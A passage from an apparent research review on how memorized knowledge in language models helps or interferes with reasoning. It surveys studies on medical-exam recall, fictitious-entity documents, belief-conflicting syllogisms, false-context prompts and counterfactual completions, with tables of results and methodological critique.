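Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, studied recall on medical examinations by testing a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 public questions. The larger models were 8.7 points more accurate on average.

Each model's familiarity with the questions was estimated by showing it only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the written question tested the same knowledge as the original. This part used 2,576 questions and excluded a set whose options were always yes, no or maybe.

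On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. When they had to answer without seeing the options, the difference was 14.5 points. The table gives these differences for each pair, with the smaller model first.

| Pair | Questions reconstructed | Advantage on reconstructed questions, with options | Advantage without options |
|---|---|---|---|
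| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.5%, 25.9% | 11.6, 4.7 points | 19.9, 10.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 21.2%, 21.1% | 6.3, 4.2 | 10.6, 13.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 13.8%, 26.8% | 6.3, 6.0 | 14.5, 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 9.3%, 17.3% | 12.9, 5.1 | 14.3, 11.7 |
| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 11.1%, 20.9% | 8.0, 6.2 | 17.5, 18.3 |
| MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 15.5%, 17.9% | 9.5, 8.2 | 16.3, 16.8 |

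With the options visible, the advantage is smaller for the larger model in all six pairs. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the larger models already score 84% to 89% on the questions they cannot reconstruct. The advantage shrinks in only three pairs when measured as an odds ratio, and in only three when the options are removed and scores are much lower. These results do not show that familiarity generally helps larger models less.

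Several of the pairs also differ in more than size. For example, Llama 4 Maverick came out nine months after Llama 3.1 8B. The sizes of GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus are undisclosed. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B and 120B at the same time, so they allow a better comparison of the effect of size. The advantage with options was 11.6 points for the 20B model and 7.7 for the 120B model.

### Whether larger models win by remembering the questions

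Nananukul and Kejriwal found that, in all six pairs of models, the larger model was less likely to reconstruct the questions that only it answered correctly than questions in general. On average, it reconstructed about 22% of all questions and 6.5 points fewer, or about 15%, of those that only it got right. The opposite would be expected if larger models did better mainly because they remembered more of the questions.

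This is evidence against the simplest version of the recall view, but the comparison is not quite fair. The questions that only the larger model answers correctly are probably harder than average, which may also make them harder to reconstruct.

Recall could still help the larger model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the smaller model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the larger one can reconstruct 30% of those. The larger model answers half of the other 200 correctly, and it can reconstruct 20% of the ones it gets right and 5% of the ones it gets wrong. It can then reconstruct 26.5% of all the questions but only 20% of those that it alone answers correctly, a difference of 6.5 points, as in the study. Yet among the questions the smaller model missed, the larger one is four times as likely to reconstruct a question it gets right as one it gets wrong. A fairer test would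 make this last comparison.

The result also concerns memory of particular questions, whereas a larger model may do better because it has memorized more medical facts, which is another form of recall. The larger models led by 10.8 points on MedMCQA, where each question is about a single fact, but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the research abstract needed to answer. This difference fits that explanation, though PubMedQA scores have barely risen since 2023 and may have little room to differ.

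Reconstruction may not measure memory of the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs classified 107 of them as possible to infer from the answer options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a detail that only memory could supply. For example, if the options are four drugs for the same disease, the topic of the question is easy to guess.

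In another check, models received the first half of a question and had to supply the rest. Naming the question's source did not bring the completions closer to the original wording on average. Near-exact copies were rare, occurring in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the source named and 4 of 2,160 without it.

The 7.4-point advantage probably comes mainly from differences in difficulty between questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07). An easy question about a well-known disease is also easier to reconstruct from its options.

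Reconstruction would not be a counterfactual test even if it measured memory perfectly, because the examination question stays the same, so memory and reasoning lead to the same answer. For example, if the answer to a question about a bacterial throat infection is penicillin, a counterfactual version could give the patient a severe penicillin allergy, which would make that answer wrong.

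## Documents and premises that contradict what the model knows

On the medical questions, the right answer always matched the model's stored knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by making the model answer from a fictional or false text. In this invented example, the question is which city the tower stands in.

| Text | Right answer | What stored knowledge suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | Paris |
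| The Velmor Tower is in Dastria. | Dastria | Nothing |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon. | Lyon | Paris |

If a model does worse on the fictional text than on the true one, its knowledge was helping on the true one. If it does even worse on the false text, its knowledge is also interfering. Comparing only true and false texts, as Wu and colleagues did with their rewritten logic premises, can't separate these two effects.

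### Real documents with fictitious entities

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, measured the effect of losing help from memorized facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and replaced the names, numbers and dates to make ten fictitious versions of each. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and web searches confirmed that they did not exist. The new numbers stay near the originals and remain consistent, so the dead and injured still add up to the total casualties and events keep their order. The versions are closely matched in difficulty because the sentences and the steps to the answer stay the same.

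Each article comes with 12 questions, which combine four question classes with three answer classes. The question classes require extracting a stated fact, doing arithmetic, reasoning about dates and ages, or drawing some other inference. The right answer either changes with the entities, stays the same in every version, or is missing from the document, in which case the correct response is that it cannot be determined.

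In the table below, the accuracies cover all 12 questions, and the changes (in points) cover only the three classes that require reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, real / fictitious | Change where the answer differs | Change where the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 95.7% / 92.3% | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 93.7% / 90.3% | −8.0 | +0.4 |
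| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 91.8% / 88.8% | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 90.8% / 87.7% | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 89.1% / 86.3% | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 87.3% / 85.9% | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 78.3% / 76.9% | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7 billion | 80.9% / 75.6% | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7 billion | 69.3% / 66.4% | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when the answer changes with the document. Scores fell most on the inference questions, by 7 to 16 points, compared with 1 to 7 for arithmetic. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse when the answer stays the same. On questions with no answer in the document, the changes were mostly small, with some scores rising and others falling.

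### Whether larger models lost less

Only the two GPT-OSS models allow a clean comparison of sizes. On questions where the answer changes, the smaller model lost 7.0 points and the larger one 8.0, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Over all the questions, the relative loss was 3.4% for the smaller model and 3.6% for the larger, with odds ratios of 1.4 and 1.6. The larger model lost nothing on questions where the answer stays the same, but its advantage there could be chance. Overall, the larger model has six times the parameters but not a clearly smaller gap. Both are mixtures of experts, so they differ less in computing per answer than in size. The two Qwen models are not a clean comparison because the 35-billion one uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and is the less accurate of the two.

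More reasoning did not close the gap either. Tighidet and colleagues ran GPT-OSS at low reasoning effort for their main results. Raising the smaller model's effort to medium improved its accuracy by 3.5 points on the real documents and 2.3 on the fictitious ones, which widened the overall gap from 3.1 points to 4.4. High effort lowered both scores and left the gap at 4.4. None of the changes in the gap was significant. OLMo 3 Think, which writes a chain of thought, beat OLMo 3 Instruct by 15.0 points on the real reasoning questions and 12.6 on the fictitious ones.

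### What the real names contribute

A model might recall the answer when its reasoning fails. On the fictitious documents, Claude failed 10.8% of the reasoning questions whose answer changes, and it did 7.8 points better on the real ones. If recall explains the difference, it would have to supply the right answer for 72% of those failures. The same calculation gives 22% for Llama 3.1, 49% for the smaller GPT-OSS and 62% for the larger. On this account, the stronger models fail less often but recall the answer in a larger share of those cases, which would explain why they lose about as many points as the weaker ones.

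In one test, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so a model that answered from memory would give the original answer, which was now wrong. They report a "shortcut rate" of 2% to 3% in the four models they tested, and conclude that models rarely copy the remembered answer.

That rate understates how often errors match the original answer, because it is averaged over all questions and counts those without errors as zero. Claude's rate was 2.8% over 300 questions with ten versions each, so anywhere from 3% to 28% of its 307 errors could have matched the original answer. Even 28% is far below 72%, so recalled answers probably account for only part of the benefit. This conclusion would be weaker if a contradicting number in the document made models less likely to use their memory. Familiar names may also be easier to keep track of, though in OLMo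 3 Think the gap was no larger for documents whose names appeared more often in its training text.

Interference from stored knowledge added little to the loss of accuracy. If stored knowledge interferes, documents that mix real and invented entities should be the hardest, because they contain false statements about real things. Six of the seven models tested were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the entities were replaced, but accuracy was less than a point higher when all of them were replaced.

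### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Interference is much larger in some logic problems. "All birds have wings, and all pigs are birds, so all pigs have wings" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on such arguments and instructed them to judge only whether the conclusion follows. Their own benchmark, CounterLogic, has 1,800 questions in nine forms of argument. They built it from nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and sometimes inverted the order. Half of the arguments are valid, and half of the conclusions are true.

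Across CounterLogic and five other datasets, accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72% when the content agreed with the model's knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, a gap of 14 points. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap on CounterLogic, but the gap exceeded 30 points for two forms of argument that involve negation.

The gap averages 14 points overall, but 27 on a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises) and only about 4 on CounterLogic. For the other four datasets, the experimenters had no labels for which conclusions were true and used the models' own judgements instead, so each model's scores are based on a different division of the questions. The syllogisms are therefore the best place to look for an effect of model size.

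Joishy and colleagues also tried a remedy they call Flag & Reason. They asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, then asked in a second message whether it followed from the premises. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Asking both questions in one message did not help. The table gives the syllogism scores for three pairs of models and the gaps calculated from those scores.

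| Model | Ordinary prompt: agrees / conflicts | Gap in points | After flagging: agrees / conflicts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% / 91.7% | 7.5 | 91.8% / 76.1% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.0% / 62.9% | 32.1 | 95.4% / 95.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9% / 28.0% | 59.9 | 90.2% / 45.6% | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.5% / 49.3% | 47.2 | 94.2% / 80.7% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% / 42.5% | 53.2 | 87.5% / 54.6% | 32.9 |
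| GPT-4o | 97.4% / 76.1% | 21.3 | 99.7% / 99.8% | −0.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, the gap is wider in the larger Llama than in the smaller one, but narrower in the larger Qwen. Measured as an odds ratio, however, the gap is about 11 for both Llamas and rises from 19 in the smaller Qwen to 28 in the larger. The smaller Llama's gap may be small because the model tends to say yes. These arguments are all valid, so yes is always the right answer, and a model with that tendency would do well whether or not it believed the conclusion.

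Flagging helped the larger model more in all three pairs. It nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-4o and the larger Llama, so they could judge these arguments correctly but hadn't under the ordinary prompt. The smaller models still had gaps of 16 to 45 points. Like the worked examples for base-9 addition, flagging changed how the model used what it had already learned.

On another dataset, LogicBench, flagging raised the smaller Llama's accuracy on valid arguments from 58% to 88% where the content conflicted with the model's knowledge, but lowered it from 63% to 43% where the content agreed. A model that tended to answer the second question with the opposite of its answer to the first would produce this pattern, so part of the average improvement may not come from better reasoning.

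In one comparison, training for reasoning mattered more than size. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a gap of 30 points on the syllogisms, while a Llama of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 had a gap of 1 point and OpenAI's o3-mini had no gap.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found no steady trend with size. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 62% when logic agreed with belief and 41% when it did not, while the 3-billion version scored 82% and 35%, so the gap more than doubled. The 70-billion Llama 3.3 still had a gap of 32 points, while GPT-OSS 20B, with far fewer parameters, scored 99% and 98%. A reasoning model can still have a large gap, since an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to write out its thinking scored 86% and 58%.

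### One false sentence against a known fact

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the fullest evidence about size within model families in *Memory vs. Context?*. They tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The facts covered six subjects, including capitals, official languages and book authors.

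Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. For capitals, the rank correlation between size and the share of memorized answers was 0.82 in the seven Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text, and 0.90 in the five untuned Qwen3 models, but only 0.14 in the tuned Qwen3 models. Later training lowered the share of memorized answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

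Some of the trend arises because a model cannot fall back on a fact it never learned. When the prompt contained no false statement, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of them correctly under the same condition.

The prompt also leaves open which source the model should trust. It doesn't tell the model to accept that London is the capital of Poland, so a model that answers "Warsaw" may be correcting an error. The answer then depends heavily on how the question is worded. The tuned Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters never gave the memorized capital in the question-and-answer form, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Pythia, the difference between the most and least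 favourable of five wordings grew from 23 points in the 160-million-parameter model to 90 in the 12-billion one, so the largest model could be pushed strongly towards either answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models simply give less weight to the prompt, and Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between prompt and memory is not a stable property of a model.

All 31 models followed the text more often when a longer, fluent passage of about 120 tokens supported the false claim. Models follow the text less often when it contradicts a better-known fact, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). When a prompt called for both the text and the model's own knowledge, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the text by 31% to 40% in five models.

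Recent models can also rely too much on a text in the prompt. In *Task Matters* (2025), the correct answer was the one GPT-5.2 had memorized, and the model had to ignore the passage it was given. It scored 89% when the passage did not contradict the memorized answer, 72% when the contradiction was implausible, and 34% when it was plausible. The model's size is undisclosed, so the result does not show whether scale affects this tendency.

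### When knowledge helps with a hypothetical

A hypothetical question can require a model to combine a false premise with stored knowledge. For example, to work out which currency shops in Oslo would take if the city were in Japan, a model has to set aside the fact that Oslo is in Norway but still use the fact that Japan's currency is the yen.

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied how five early models handle premises that contradict what they know. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two endings for a sentence such as "Families would feed cats with fish/cabbages" after different openings. The table shows how often each model preferred the right ending, calculated from their results on the larger of two sets of sentences.

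| Model | "Because cats are carnivores" (fish) | "If cats were vegetarians" (cabbages) | The same, then "In reality" (fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 97.5% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| MPNet | 84.4% | 66.9% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa | 73.5% | 61.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | 70.5% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| BERT | 85.7% | 34.2% | 60.6% |

GPT-3 did best in every column, but its gap between the carnivore and vegetarian sentences was 26 points, compared with 17 for the much smaller GPT-2. In the last column, the other models often still preferred "cabbages" after the sentence had returned to reality, so part of their success probably came from responding to the nearby word "vegetarians" rather than to the meaning of "if".

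Li and colleagues also report that stronger world knowledge was associated with better counterfactual completions. For each sentence, they measured the model's preference between the endings without any opening and again after the "if" clause. They used the first measurement as the strength of the model's knowledge. The two measurements were strongly correlated in every model, at 0.61 to 0.91.

The direction of this correlation is doubtful. They describe both measures as the difference between the log-probabilities of the counterfactual and the real-world ending. If they subtracted in the same order both times, a positive correlation means the opposite of what they conclude. Suppose the "if" clause always makes "cabbages" 20 times as likely relative to "fish". If "fish" was 5 times as likely as "cabbages" without the clause, "cabbages" is 4 times as likely as "fish" with it. If "fish" was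 50 times as likely, it is still 2.5 times as likely with the clause. Across such sentences the two measures would have a perfect positive correlation, even though stronger knowledge made the counterfactual harder. Their description leaves open whether they reversed one of the subtractions.

GPT-3's results are compatible with the idea that knowledge helps, but the helpful knowledge may be about vegetarians rather than cats. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a model that has often read a fact has also read more hypothetical sentences about it. They contrast their finding with the results on famous quotations, for which McKenzie and colleagues proposed the strong-prior explanation, and think that a clear signal such as "if" may explain the difference.

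*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), however, compared languages and found that models made more errors in following counterfactual texts in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, where they recalled facts well. In one example, the text placed Li Wei in Russia and Sergey in China. Asked who lived in Russia, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model replied that Li Wei did not, because the name was Chinese. The model had no fact about this Li Wei to recall, only an association between names and countries.

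Combining a premise with stored knowledge remained difficult for later models. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested models on multi-step questions and found that they often used their stored knowledge alone. Further training on such questions did not reliably fix this, and it often damaged the stored knowledge that the questions also required.
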